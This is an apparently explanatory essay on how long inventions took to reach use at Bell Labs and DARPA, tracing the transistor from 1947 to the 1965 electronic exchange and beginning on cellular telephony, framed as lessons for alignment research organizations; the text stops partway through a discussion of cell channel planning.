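# How long research took to reach use at Bell Labs and DARPA, and what alignment research organizations could copy

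## What counts as discovery and use, and how the two organizations worked

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was the research and development company of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the telephone network of the United States. It opened in 1925 and kept its original form until an antitrust case broke up AT&T's telephone business in 1984. Its staff invented the transistor and wrote the Unix operating system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a branch of the US Department of Defense that has paid companies and universities to do research since 1958. Its programs produced stealth aircraft and the computer network that grew into the internet. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) lists American agencies for intelligence, homeland security and energy research that borrowed DARPA's methods,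 and a Japanese program that drew on them in part.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. If AI advances quickly, the speed of this research matters, because a method protects nobody until a developer applies it to a system that people use. For example, if a new generation of models appears every year and a test for deceptive behavior takes five years to go from first paper to routine use, developers will have released five generations without the test. Its designers will also have developed it on much weaker models than the ones they now need to test. The delay matters less if methods carry over from one generation to the next, or if AI progress slows. Still, people who run alignment organizations have reason to ask what made the delay long or short at Bell Labs and DARPA, and how much of it the researchers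 could control.

### Four dates and the lags between them

An invention's idea date is the year someone first wrote the concept down, and its demonstration date is the year someone first showed it working. First use is when people outside the research group first rely on it for a practical purpose. Widespread use is when it has become an ordinary choice in its field or for the public. A lag is the number of years between two of these dates, and it means very little unless both dates are given.

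In an invented example, an engineer at a telephone laboratory writes down a design in 1950 for a box that locates leaks in buried cable. In 1953 the engineer's colleagues get one to work on a test cable. In 1955 one city's telephone company starts using the box to decide where to send its repair crews, and by 1970 most telephone companies own such boxes and use them routinely.

| From | To | Lag |
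|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (1953) | First use (1955) | 2 years |
| Idea (1950) | First use (1955) | 5 years |
| Demonstration (1953) | Widespread use (1970) | 17 years |
| Idea (1950) | Widespread use (1970) | 20 years |

An admirer of the laboratory could say an invention took two years to reach use and a critic could say twenty, both using correct dates, because they count different events as discovery and use. For the same reason, two years for one invention and twenty for another don't show that the first laboratory was ten times as fast unless both periods were measured between the same kinds of events.

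Bell Labs left good evidence for dating ideas and demonstrations. Noll (2015) recalls in *Memories* that every engineer and scientist there kept a bound, numbered notebook, and that a colleague read and signed any entry that might lead to a patent. The start of DARPA's work is harder to date because, as Cheney and Van Atta point out, the agency often paid for small trial projects before it opened a full program, so a program's official start can fall well after the idea. Widespread use is the hardest to date because someone has to decide how common a technology must be before its use counts as ordinary.

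The average lag is also biased, whichever dates are chosen, because it leaves out devices that never reached use. Cheney and Van Atta concede that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that their own cases lean toward programs on which information was easy to get. Lags from famous cases therefore show how long successful projects took, not how likely a project was to succeed.

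### What fills the years

Four kinds of work or waiting take up most of the time between a working model and an ordinary product: making the thing reliable, making it affordable, getting permission to use it, and fitting it into or replacing the installed plant (the equipment already in service). These stages overlap, and a laboratory has much more control over some than others.

A laboratory has more control over the reliability stage than over any other. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) describes how Kelly, the president of Bell Labs from 1951 to 1959, divided development into three steps. Engineers first built a laboratory model. After tests and changes, they built a preproduction model and tried it in the field. Only then did they draw up the final design for manufacture. Earlier in Kelly's career, his group had raised the life of the vacuum tubes in telephone repeaters, the amplifiers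 along a long-distance line, from 1,000 hours to 80,000, or from about six weeks of continuous service to about nine years. More engineers and better materials can shorten this stage, but only to a point, because engineers who want to know that a tube lasts nine years must either wait nine years or trust a quicker test.

A laboratory controls only part of a product's cost. Its designers can choose parts that are easy to make, but the cost also depends on the factory and on how many units it makes. In a 1950s booklet, Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, counted 28,000 kinds of telephone apparatus and equipment that its factories had made in one recent year. It made only 39 of them in quantities above a million, and more than 7,500 in quantities of one to nine, which are too small to benefit from mass production however good the design.

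Permission comes mostly from outside the laboratory. A radio system needs frequencies from the government, a telephone company needs its regulator's consent to charge customers for what it spends, and a weapon needs an armed service that agrees to take it. Researchers can supply evidence, but they do not control how long the decision takes. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) is a fair example of how long this takes, although it concerned a fee and not a device. It determined how much of a payment between two companies in the AT&T group California's telephone customers should pay. Pacific Telephone filed the application in February 1975, two accountants on the commission's staff worked on the fee for about two years, and the decision came in June 1979.

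Equipment already in place can delay the use of a new device, even one that is reliable, cheap and legal. According to Western Electric, telephone equipment had to last, and every new part had to work with the older equipment around it. A laboratory can help by designing the new device to fit the old equipment. If it doesn't fit, the owner of the old equipment has to decide whether to scrap it. In the telephone business the owner was seldom the customer, because the telephone companies kept title even to the equipment they installed on customers' premises, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Drawing on research for a history of Western Electric, Butler (2010) concludes in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that AT&T, as a monopoly, often waited to introduce its own innovations and could spread them out over time to protect its returns.

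The leak finder shows why it matters which stage is slowest. Suppose the two years between demonstration and first use were spent making it reliable, and the next fifteen were spent lowering its price and waiting for older equipment to wear out. A laboratory that did that reliability work in half the time would have brought widespread use forward by only one year out of twenty.

### The Bell System around 1950

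AT&T and its companies were known as the Bell System. AT&T was the parent company and coordinated the rest. Bell Labs, which AT&T owned jointly with Western Electric, did the research and development. Western Electric manufactured the equipment, bought what it did not make, and installed the switching machinery in the exchanges. The users were 22 regional telephone companies, usually called the operating companies, and AT&T's Long Lines department, which carried calls between regions.

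AT&T's scale is hard to match today. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. It employed 598,000 people. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90 percent of the market. Bell Labs thus had an in-house deployer, a part of the same organization that could put its results into service, so it did not have to look for a first customer.

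The researchers Bell Labs is remembered for were a small part of a very large engineering firm. Watzinger and colleagues count about 6,000 employees in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) describes the staff roughly a decade later, when it had grown to about 11,000, and again about a third were professional scientists and engineers. About 85 percent of these professionals were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The other 15 percent, about 500 people, were the research staff, a little under 5 percent of all employees. Noll, who worked there in the 1960s, puts the share at about 6 percent for most of the laboratories' history.

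Those physicists did have unusual freedom. According to Nelson, management avoided telling established scientists not to pursue a subject. It steered research mainly by hiring people in fields that might bear on communications, and it favored scientists who also liked devices. But laboratory policy discouraged researchers from taking a device further than a simple working model, for fear that device work would crowd out science. Another group then took over. For example, management set up a separate development team within months of the transistor's invention.

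Kelly's scheme for the whole chain, as quoted by Pierce, had three parts. Research and "fundamental development", the exploratory engineering that follows close behind a discovery, had no schedule. Specific development, the design of a particular product, followed a strict schedule. Systems engineering, with about 10 percent of the technical staff, came between them. Systems engineers knew the telephone plant and kept in touch with the operating companies, and they decided which new systems were worth developing, what each should do and what it should cost. Kelly held that a project should not begin until the knowledge for it existed. His example was the Nike antiaircraft missile. The planning study found one gap, in radar, and Bell Labs closed it by research before starting on the missile. In Kelly's experience, organizations that mixed research into development to save time had lost time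 instead, but he was describing his own arrangements and gave no figures for the other organizations.

Several practices kept the parts in contact. Research, development and systems engineering shared a building. Noll describes a program that sent laboratory staff to work at a telephone company for a few months, to see how people there did the job and perhaps find a better way. Bell Labs also set up branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, following a plan that Kelly outlined in 1943, so that the engineers who finished a design worked beside the people who would make it. Pierce, who spent years at Bell Labs under Kelly, admired the scheme but thought that it depended on strong leadership. Without that leadership, he thought, research could easily drift away from the company's purposes, and systems engineers could lose touch with both the science and the factory.

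Western Electric paid for specific development and design at Bell Labs. AT&T paid for research, fundamental development and systems engineering, and recovered the cost from the operating companies. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, each operating company paid AT&T 1 percent of its adjusted revenues under a "license contract" until October 1974, after which AT&T billed them for its measured costs plus a return. The fee also covered advice and central services, and in the 1970s only about 40 percent of the expense originated at Bell Labs. Telephone customers ultimately paid through their monthly bills, as Thompson notes in *Bell Labs*. This added little to their bills, since by Noll's figures the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenues on research and development in the mid-1960s, and about 0.3 percent on research alone.

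A levy on revenue gave researchers an income that did not depend on any one product's success, but regulators challenged it. The California Public Utilities Commission (1949) pressed Pacific Telephone to negotiate its fee down to no more than $1,850,000, while the company defended the contract as fair. Thirty years later, the commission's staff argued that most of the research led to Western Electric's products and that Western Electric should pay for it. They assigned to this category $154 million of the $218 million that Bell Labs had billed for research and fundamental development in a then-recent year. They also found pairs of projects, such as "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices" and "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", in which people in the same departments worked on both projects with money from different sources. On the staff's reading, Western Electric began paying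 once something had proved technically feasible. If so, the change of payer came close to the demonstration date, and the work could move from one budget to the other while staying in the same building.

### ARPA and DARPA from 1958

The Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. Its early budgets went largely to big projects in space, missiles and nuclear test detection. The Vietnam War shaped much of its work in the late 1960s, and from the late 1970s much of its work was on new kinds of weapons.

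DARPA does all its research through contracts with outside organizations, chiefly companies and universities, and has no laboratories of its own. The central figure is the program manager, who serves for three to five years, chooses a technical goal and pays several teams to reach it. In the typical case that Cheney and Van Atta describe, the manager learns from the military what it lacks and from researchers what may soon be possible. The manager may then pay for a small trial of the main idea. If that goes well, the manager draws up a program with ambitious goals, a budget and an end date. The head of the manager's office and then the agency's director must approve it. DARPA is also willing to stop projects that do not perform.

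George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, left a list of questions that a program manager should be able to answer before receiving funding. They cover the aim in plain words, current practice and its limits, what is new in the approach, who cares, the risks, the cost, the time, and the "exams" for judging progress midway and at the end. The last two are directly relevant to lags, since a manager has to commit to a duration and to tests along the way to answer them. The list has no question about who will buy or maintain the result, although "Who cares?" comes close.

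Practice varied a good deal around this pattern. Some programs began with the director and others with Congress. Between 2001 and 2008, the director, Anthony Tether, ran the agency in an unusually top-down way. Several people Cheney and Van Atta interviewed for their study of nine programs called their own program atypical. "The DARPA model" is therefore a simplification, but short terms and outside contractors recur throughout.

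DARPA differs most from the Bell System in who puts results into use. DARPA does not operate aircraft or ships, so a successful program's result enters service only if the Army, the Navy or the Air Force adopts it, pays for its further development and fields it. The services are free to decline. DARPA calls a result's move into a fielded system or a major development program "transition".

DARPA came close to turning down stealth. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official in charge of air warfare programs, suggested a combat aircraft that radar could hardly detect. DARPA paid several aircraft companies for studies, and Lockheed, which the agency had not invited, asked to join without payment. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA's managers decided that only a full-scale flight demonstration would convince anyone, but Heilmeier refused to go ahead without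 the Air Force's backing. The Air Force saw little value in such an aircraft. It assumed that a shape built to evade radar would fly badly, and it had other projects to protect, above all the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, took the matter to the Air Force chief of staff, General David Jones. They agreed that the Air Force would support the program so long as the money did not come out of its existing programs. The flight program began in 1976, though the Air Force still doubted that it wanted the aircraft.

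## The transistor, 1947 to 1965

Bell Labs invented the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies or switches an electric current, while looking for better telephone components. The Bell System was well organized to use it, since Western Electric could manufacture transistors and the operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric. Even so, transistors entered telephone service about five years after the first one worked, at about the same time as a company outside the Bell System put one in a hearing aid. The first large electronic telephone exchange opened more than seventeen years after the first transistor.

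### The search for a solid amplifier and switch

A telephone network needs amplifiers because a voice signal loses energy as heat in the wire. Bell Laboratories Record's *The Transistor* (1958), a tenth-anniversary issue by engineers at Bell Labs and Western Electric, reports that the wires between New York and Los Angeles cut the signal's power by a factor of about three followed by three thousand zeros. Some 10,000 vacuum tubes, in amplifiers along the route, made up for this loss. In a vacuum tube, a small voltage controls a stream of electrons from a piece of hot metal. Heating the metal took between half a watt and five watts in the common types, even when no one was talking, and the tubes wore out.

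A telephone exchange uses large numbers of switches, which open or close electrical paths, to work out where a call should go and to connect the two lines. Most of the switches in service were relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. A relay takes several thousandths of a second to operate. Vacuum tubes switch far faster, but an exchange would have had to keep all its tubes hot, and the power would have cost too much.

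Mervin Kelly wanted a solid device to replace both relays and tubes. According to IEEE-USA InSight, he formed a group to study solids in 1936, when he became director of research, and hired the physicist William Shockley for it. The war interrupted the work, and Kelly restarted it in 1945 with a larger group under Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan. That April, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, Shockley designed an amplifier in which an external electric field would change how many electrons could carry current through a piece of germanium or silicon. The design did not work; Nelson reports that the effect was about a thousandth of what Shockley had calculated, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

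The physicist John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain tested this explanation and looked for a way around the trapped electrons. One of their experiments produced an amplifier that worked on a different principle.

Germanium and silicon are semiconductors, which conduct electricity less well than metals do. Current moves through them as electrons, which have a negative charge, and as "holes", which are gaps left by missing electrons and behave like positive charges. Traces of other elements determine whether the material is n-type, with more electrons than holes, or p-type, with more holes than electrons.

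On December 16, 1947, Bardeen and Brattain pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a slab of germanium. They fed a weak signal into one contact while a battery drove current through the other. The first contact injected holes, which flowed through the germanium to the second contact and increased the current there. The signal at the second contact was up to 100 times as strong as the signal at the first. A week later, the two men demonstrated the device, the point-contact transistor, to the laboratory's managers.

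The idea for the point-contact transistor is harder to date, because nobody had described the device before it worked. Kelly had set the general goal eleven years before the demonstration, and Shockley had designed a different amplifier less than three years before it. The lags below therefore run from the demonstration.

### Why a second design replaced the first

Until then, physicists had focused almost entirely on the more common carrier in a material. The experiment showed that the rarer one mattered too, and according to Nelson, this was the insight Shockley needed to develop a better design, the junction transistor. He spent most of 1949 writing a book that set out its principles.

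A junction transistor is a single crystal with three regions, such as a very thin p-type layer between two n-type ones, and has no contacts pressing on its surface. A small voltage between the first n-type region and the thin layer lets electrons into the layer. The layer is so thin that most of them pass through to the other n-type region, where a second voltage drives them around the output circuit. A small change in the first voltage therefore produces a larger change in the output.

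The point-contact transistor was fragile and erratic. Early ones, Nelson writes, could change their behavior when someone slammed a door. Workers had to "form" one of the contacts with pulses of current, and ten years later Bell Labs still did not fully understand why this worked. The device was noisy, and it handled on-off pulses better than smoothly varying voice signals. With the junction transistor, engineers could calculate what a given crystal would do and test it partway through manufacture. Bell Labs had a reliable junction transistor by 1951. The point-contact type hardly reached the market, apart from Western Electric's telephone equipment and some hearing aids, according to PBS's *The Point-Contact Transistor's (Only) Moment of Glory* (1999).

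### From the experiment to the factory

Nelson counts about thirteen people who played a major part in the research at some point. The whole solid-state group cost roughly half a million dollars a year, and probably less than half of its members worked on semiconductors. The group had no assigned division of labor. Members dropped their own work to help with a colleague's problem if it interested them, and metallurgists from another department made the very pure germanium needed for the experiments. In its early reports, the group gave its purpose as knowledge of semiconductors and did not mention an amplifier, but Shockley badly wanted one and drew the others toward that goal.

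Nelson argues that this informality let the group change direction quickly after results that no one could have planned for. The group did change direction, working on three amplifier designs in a few years. His evidence for everyday cooperation is weaker, and he admits that he found few specific examples. He also doubts that such an invention required a company like AT&T. Researchers at Purdue University were doing work on germanium that might have led to the transistor, and he thinks the main alternative was a university with strong science departments and some scientists who liked devices.

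Unlike Purdue, Bell Labs was part of the Bell System, where engineers who designed telephone circuits learned of the discovery within days. They began looking for uses well before there was a product. One of them, R. L. Wallace, recalls in the Bell Laboratories Record that each member of his group received a sliver of germanium, a few words of advice, and instructions to make a transistor and find out what it was good for. Designs improved so fast that many transistors were obsolete before anyone had wired them into a circuit.

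In 1948 management set up a separate development group, led by the electrical engineer Jack Morton. By 1950 more people were working on development than on research. According to IEEE-USA InSight, Morton's group ran an experimental production line to learn how to make transistors and to supply samples to possible military and civilian users. Meanwhile the laboratories' chemists and metallurgists found better ways to prepare semiconductor material. Gordon Teal pulled large single crystals slowly out of molten germanium. William Pfann invented zone refining, which purifies a bar by moving a narrow molten section along it. Western Electric opened the first commercial production line in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in October 1951, less than four years after the demonstration.

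The point-contact transistor was harder to manufacture than anyone had expected. J. E. Genther, a Western Electric engineer, writes in the Bell Laboratories Record that it had looked simple, rugged and easy to mass-produce in plastic. His colleagues tested samples in the factory's gatehouse, which had no air conditioning, and found that heat and damp changed them. Hardly any two transistors behaved alike, and too few met the Bell System's requirements. Bell Labs had a branch in the same factory, so its designers heard about failures quickly and could work on them with the people who had found them.

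Even so, solving these problems took several successive manufacturing processes. To make the first junction transistors, engineers had to grow a crystal containing a layer a thousandth of an inch thick, which Genther says took them months to learn. In 1955 Western Electric introduced the alloy process, which melts an impurity into each side of a thin wafer and was the first to rely on measurement instead of craft skill. The next process, diffusion, lets impurities soak into a hot crystal to a controlled depth. By 1954, after years of work, researchers had identified the traces of contamination that spoiled it. Diffusion raised transistors' maximum frequency about a hundredfold.

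Rapid improvement also had a drawback, since a factory cannot make a device cheaply until its design stops changing, as Genther points out. J. A. Baird, an assistant director of military systems development at Bell Labs, makes the same point about getting transistor circuits into production. Close contact between research and manufacture probably shortened each step of development, but it also kept giving people reasons to start another.

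### Uses inside the Bell System

The first use was in the card translator, a machine for routing long-distance calls. When a customer or operator dialed a distant number, the exchange had to use the first six digits to choose a route, with alternatives in case the first was busy. The translator held a stack of about 1,200 punched metal cards. It moved the card for the dialed code so that beams of light passed through only some of the holes in the stack. More than 100 light-sensitive transistors detected the beams, and transistor amplifiers strengthened their signals enough to control the rest of the equipment. The exchange around the translator still ran on relays and mechanical switches.

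Published dates for this first use, in the card translator, range from 1952 to 1954. Genther gives 1952, and according to PBS, Western Electric began building transistors into long-distance switching equipment that year. But A. E. Ritchie, a switching engineer writing in the same 1958 issue as Genther, says the machine was introduced five years earlier, which suggests 1953. Bell's technical description, *The Card Translator for Nationwide Dialing*, appeared in September 1953. A month later, *The 4A Crossbar Toll System for Nationwide Dialing* (Myers, 1953) reported that about 70 key offices were getting the type of exchange that used the translator. According to Telephone World's *Historical 4A/4M Crossbar Tandem List*, engineers had perfected the translator by 1953 and then added it to six older exchanges. IEEE-USA InSight dates the first use to 1954.

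The most likely explanation is that Western Electric was building the machines in 1952, exchanges were relying on them by 1953, and installation continued in 1954. If so, exchanges first used them in 1953, five to six years after the demonstration. Genther's earlier date would shorten the lag by about a year.

The first large-scale use of the transistor was in telephones with built-in amplifiers. Most were for people with impaired hearing, and others were for noisy places, customers with weak voices and very long lines. Each had a single transistor that drew its power over the telephone line, which was not practical with a vacuum tube. According to the Bell Laboratories Record, specific development began in 1952 and Western Electric started production in 1954. By June 1958 more than 100,000 were in use. Of these, 70,000 were for the hard of hearing, and the company knew of only one transistor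 failure among them in two years.

Transistors also made amplifiers possible in places with little electric power. The Telephone Museum records that the first transistorized telephone repeater began operating in Americus, Georgia, on April 12, 1954. Bell also ran a field trial in Georgia of its P1 system for rural lines, which added four conversations to a pair of wires that had carried one. The equipment sat on a pole near the customers and drew about two-thirds of a watt when idle and two watts during a call, so batteries could run it. During the trial, a solar battery powered one terminal for a long period.

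Transistors were slower to replace tubes in ordinary equipment. The Bell System was buying hundreds of thousands of small repeaters a year for lines between nearby exchanges. A transistor version was half the size, saved power and needed no change to the rest of the network. Yet its first field trial had only just begun in mid-1958, with production planned for 1959. In the same anniversary issue, D. F. Hoth, who planned future transmission systems at Bell Labs, wrote that transistors had so far made "only a minor impact on the telephone plant". By then almost a third of the laboratories' work for the Bell System was on transistor technology and its uses.

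The larger gains came from systems that engineers had rejected as impractical with tubes. One was pulse-code modulation, which sends speech as numbers. The equipment measures the strength of a voice signal 8,000 times a second and turns each measurement into seven on-off pulses, enough to distinguish 128 levels. An eighth pulse carries information about the call, such as whether someone has hung up. With 24 conversations taking turns, and one extra pulse per round to keep the two ends in step, the line carries

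(24 × 8 + 1) × 8,000 = 1,544,000 pulses a second.

Telephone cables weaken and distort pulses this fast, but a repeater only has to detect whether a pulse is there and send a fresh one, so noise does not build up along the route. The method needs a repeater about every 6,000 feet. Bell Labs had studied it with tubes and found that powering so many repeaters cost too much. An experimental tube repeater used 18.5 watts, while a transistor one used 0.6 watts and handled pulses more than ten times as fast.

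The T1 carrier telephone system put 24 conversations on two pairs of wires that had previously carried two, which mattered in cities where the underground ducts had no room for more cable. A field experiment was under way in June 1958, and the Bell System put T1 into commercial service in 1962, between fourteen and fifteen years after the first transistor.

The electronic exchange took longest. Its central control scanned each customer's line in turn and spent only a few millionths of a second on each operation, so one set of controls could serve everybody. It followed instructions stored in a changeable memory, and the telephone company could add a service by changing the memory's contents. By 1958 Bell Labs had a model running in the laboratory and planned a trial at Morris, Illinois, for late 1959. Many parts of that model were not transistors, including the gas-filled tubes that connected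 conversations and the light beam that read the permanent memory from photographic plates. AT&T opened its first commercial electronic exchange, the No. 1 ESS, at Succasunna, New Jersey, in 1965. That was 29 years after Kelly had set up the research that he hoped would replace the relay.

### Why the owner was no faster than its licensees

Sonotone introduced a hearing aid with a transistor on December 29, 1952. It also contained two miniature vacuum tubes, because transistors were still too noisy for the first stages of amplification. Even so, the one transistor made the batteries last considerably longer. Texas Instruments and IDEA, a small electronics company, brought out the Regency, the first commercial transistor radio, in time for Christmas 1954.

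| Use | First use | Years since December 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonotone hearing aid | December 1952 | 5 |
| Card translator (Bell System) | 1953, possibly 1952 | 5 to 6, possibly 4 to 5 |
| Amplifier telephones (Bell System) | 1954 | 6 to 7 |
| Regency radio | Late 1954 | 7 |
| T1 carrier (Bell System) | 1962 | 14 to 15 |
| No. 1 ESS exchange (Bell System) | 1965 | 17 to 18 |

The Bell System and its licensees, then, first used transistors at about the same time, but the licensees used far more of them. According to the Bell Laboratories Record, US sales rose from almost nothing in 1952 to $69 million in 1957, when buyers took 29 million transistors. The Bell System's first large-scale use, in the 100,000 amplifier telephones, had needed about a third of 1 percent of that number over four years. By 1958 transistors had completely replaced tubes in hearing aids, but not in electronics as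 a whole. Nelson, writing a few years later, found that tubes still brought in roughly twice as much money as transistors.

The armed services adopted transistors early because they cared more about size, weight and power than price. Bell Labs began military studies in about 1951 and finished TRADIC, which Baird calls the first fully solid-state digital computer in operation, in January 1954. It also developed a set for the Army that sent radar data over telephone lines. The set used 200 transistors and 40 tubes where the earlier version had used 370 tubes, and it took up a fifth of the space. Baird says transistors sometimes entered military equipment faster than commercial systems could adopt them. Bell Labs worked for both the military and the telephone system, so a lack of skill there probably didn't delay the telephone uses.

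The closest comparison is between the Sonotone hearing aid and the amplifier telephone, which each used one transistor to help people hear. Sonotone was selling its hearing aid in the same year that Bell Labs began work specifically on the telephone. Hearing aid owners already expected to replace batteries and could take the device back to a shop for repair, but a telephone company had to send someone to the customer's home and would own the set for many years.

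An electronic exchange needed transistors that lasted even longer, so it had to wait for better ones than those that worked well enough in 1953. Genther reports one failure per million hours for the transistors in the card translator. If a translator had 100 of them, one would fail about every fourteen months, which a telephone company could accept. At the same rate, a machine with 5,000 transistors would lose one about every eight days. The newer alloy transistors failed far less often. Bell Labs' Leprechaun, a military research computer with more than 5,000 of them, ran for over 15 million transistor-hours without a failure.

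The existing equipment was also cheap and good. Hoth writes that when AT&T opened its transcontinental service in 1915, the vacuum tube had no serious competitor, so even crude tubes were worth using. The transistor had to compete with tubes that could already do everything it could, and its price had only become broadly comparable to theirs by 1958. Engineers had spent years lowering the cost of long-distance systems, and many of the newer systems worked at frequencies that transistors could not reach. Hoth expected the relay to remain the better choice for many switching jobs that did not need high speed.

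An electronic exchange also had to be designed from scratch. Replacing each relay with transistors would have wasted most of the transistors' speed, since the savings came from sharing one fast set of controls among all the customers. The ringing current for ordinary telephone bells was too strong for the new switches, so Bell Labs designed a telephone that rang with a tone and tested about 300 of them at Crystal Lake, Illinois, in 1956 and 1957.

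These explanations come from the company's own engineers, who had no reason to blame their employer. A telephone company with competitors might have accepted less reliable equipment or scrapped its relays sooner, and the dates alone cannot rule that out. But the engineers' account fits the order in which uses appeared. Both inside and outside the Bell System, transistors went first to the customers who gained most from small size and low power and lost least when a transistor failed.

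### The licenses and the consent decree

Other companies could move quickly because AT&T taught them how to make transistors. Bell Labs held a meeting in September 1951 that dealt mainly with military uses. The Computer History Museum's *1952* describes a nine-day symposium in April 1952, where more than 100 people from 40 companies attended and visited the Allentown factory. Each company had paid $25,000 for a patent license, as an advance on royalties. They ranged from General Electric to Texas Instruments, then a small company. The written proceedings became the industry's standard manual, nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". At another symposium in January 1956, Bell Labs taught the licensees about diffusion, which it had mastered less than two years earlier.

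Morton had argued for sharing the technology because AT&T could use the improvements that others made. AT&T also had a legal reason to share it. In January 1949 the US government had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies, claiming among other things that AT&T refused to license patents in order to keep rivals out of the telephone equipment business. Watzinger and colleagues quote Intel co-founder Gordon Moore crediting the lawsuit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started. The sources do not show how much each motive contributed to AT&T's licensing.

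The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, lobbied against a breakup. In January 1956 the government and AT&T settled the case with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3 percent of all US patents in force, without royalties. The exceptions were General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with AT&T. For later patents AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty. The decree also barred it from any business other than telecommunications, which later limited what it could do with Unix.

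Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether free access to patents leads to more invention. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. To measure how much invention built on each group, they counted citations from other companies' new patents. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. From 1955, as word of the settlement spread, the Bell patents were cited more often, and through 1960 they received 17 percent more citations than they otherwise would have.

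Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase in citations of Bell's patents. Their citations rose by 32 percent, against about 6 percent for everyone else. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which gained nothing from the decree, did not cite Bell's patents more often. This suggests that the increase did not happen simply because Bell's fields became fashionable in 1955.

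The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to AT&T's control of its own market. Other companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. These figures come from the 2017 working paper. The version published in 2020 also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

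The study provides only limited evidence about the transistor. Bardeen and Brattain's patent dates from October 1950, too late for the main sample, although including patents up to 1956 hardly changes the estimate. Citations also measure further invention rather than use. The decree came too late to explain the first products, since Sonotone and Regency had already released theirs under the paid licenses of the early 1950s. The symposium and the factory visit probably mattered more for the lag to first use than the later removal of royalties, because a company that had never made a transistor needed to learn how before the price of the patent made much difference.

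## Cellular telephony, 1947 to 1983

In December 1947, Bell Labs engineer Douglas Ring proposed in an internal memorandum that mobile telephone service cover the country with many small radio zones instead of one powerful transmitter per city, which is how cellular telephones work today. The first commercial cellular system in the United States opened almost 36 years later, on October 13, 1983.

For most of that time AT&T lacked permission to use enough radio frequencies. Several essential components were not practical before about 1970, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that assigns frequencies, probably delayed the service by four to eight years after that. The economist Thomas Hazlett puts most of the blame on the FCC in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, but these dates support a smaller share.

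### A city with three channels

AT&T opened its first mobile telephone service in St. Louis in 1946. It had three channels, and an operator connected every call (Young, 1979, *Advanced Mobile Phone Service*). Each city had one transmitter on a high site. Its signal was good for 20 to 25 miles but could disturb calls on the same frequency 60 to 100 miles away, so neighboring cities had to divide the channels among themselves. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that the telephone companies had eleven channels in the main band when he joined the mobile work at Bell Labs in 1967. The towns around Manhattan needed most of them, so only three people in Manhattan could talk at once. Customers typically paid 10 to 20 times the price of home telephone service, and there were still long waiting lists.

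Ring's solution was to use weaker transmitters, each covering only a small area, or cell. The company can then use the same frequency for another conversation a few cells away, which engineers call frequency reuse. Morven's *More information on “Ring’s Ma Bell”*, a museum page, quotes Ring's warning that the plan's final objective "cannot be realized for a long time to come".

### How cells multiply channels

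In a companion article to Young's, V. H. MacDonald gives the figures for the Advanced Mobile Phone Service (AMPS), the system that AT&T eventually built. Each call uses two frequencies, one in each direction, and each takes up 30 kilohertz, so a block of 40 megahertz (MHz) holds 666 two-way channels. Neighboring cells would interfere if they used the same channels, so engineers divide the channels into sets and give each cell one set. With seven sets, each cell has 95 channels.

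One tall transmitter with a range of 20 miles can cover a city and its suburbs, an area of about 1,200 square miles, and carry 666 calls at once. Seven cells with a radius of eight miles cover about the same area and carry 7 × 95 = 665 calls. Capacity has not increased at this stage because each channel still carries only one call. It increases when the company adds new sites halfway between the old ones. This step, called cell splitting, halves the radius of each cell and cuts its area to a quarter, so four cells fit where one did before.

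| Layout | Cell radius | Cells | Channels per cell | Calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tall transmitter | 20 miles | 1 | 666 | 666 |
| First cells | 8 miles | 7 | 95 | 665 |
| After one split | 4 miles | 28 | 95 | 2,660 |
| After two splits | 2 miles | 112 | 95 | 10,640 |
| After three splits | 1 mile | 448 | 95 | 42,560 |

Three splits multiply the number of calls by 64 without using any more frequencies. The example ignores the few channels needed to set up calls and assumes even demand across the city. In practice a company could start with a few large cells and split only the busy ones, so it did not have to pay for hundreds of sites before it had customers. MacDonald took one mile as the practical minimum radius. In smaller cells, calls would change sites too often, and the company would have trouble finding land close enough to the ideal positions.

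The number of sets depends on how far apart two cells must be before they can share channels. On a map of hexagonal cells, a planner moves *i* cells in a straight line, turns 60 degrees and moves *j* more cells to reach the nearest cell with the same set. The number of sets is then

N = i² + ij + j²,

and the distance D between the two cells, compared with the cell radius R, is

D/R = √(3N).

With i = 2 and j = 1, there are seven sets and the distance is about 4.6 radii. Bell Labs asked listeners to rate calls with different amounts of interference. Most rated a call good or excellent when the wanted signal was 17 decibels, or about 50 times, stronger than the interference. A computer simulation showed that a distance of 4.6 radii would achieve this across 90 percent of a city like Philadelphia if each site had directional antennas. With antennas that transmit equally in all directions, the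 distance had to be 6 radii, which takes twelve sets and leaves only 55 channels per cell.

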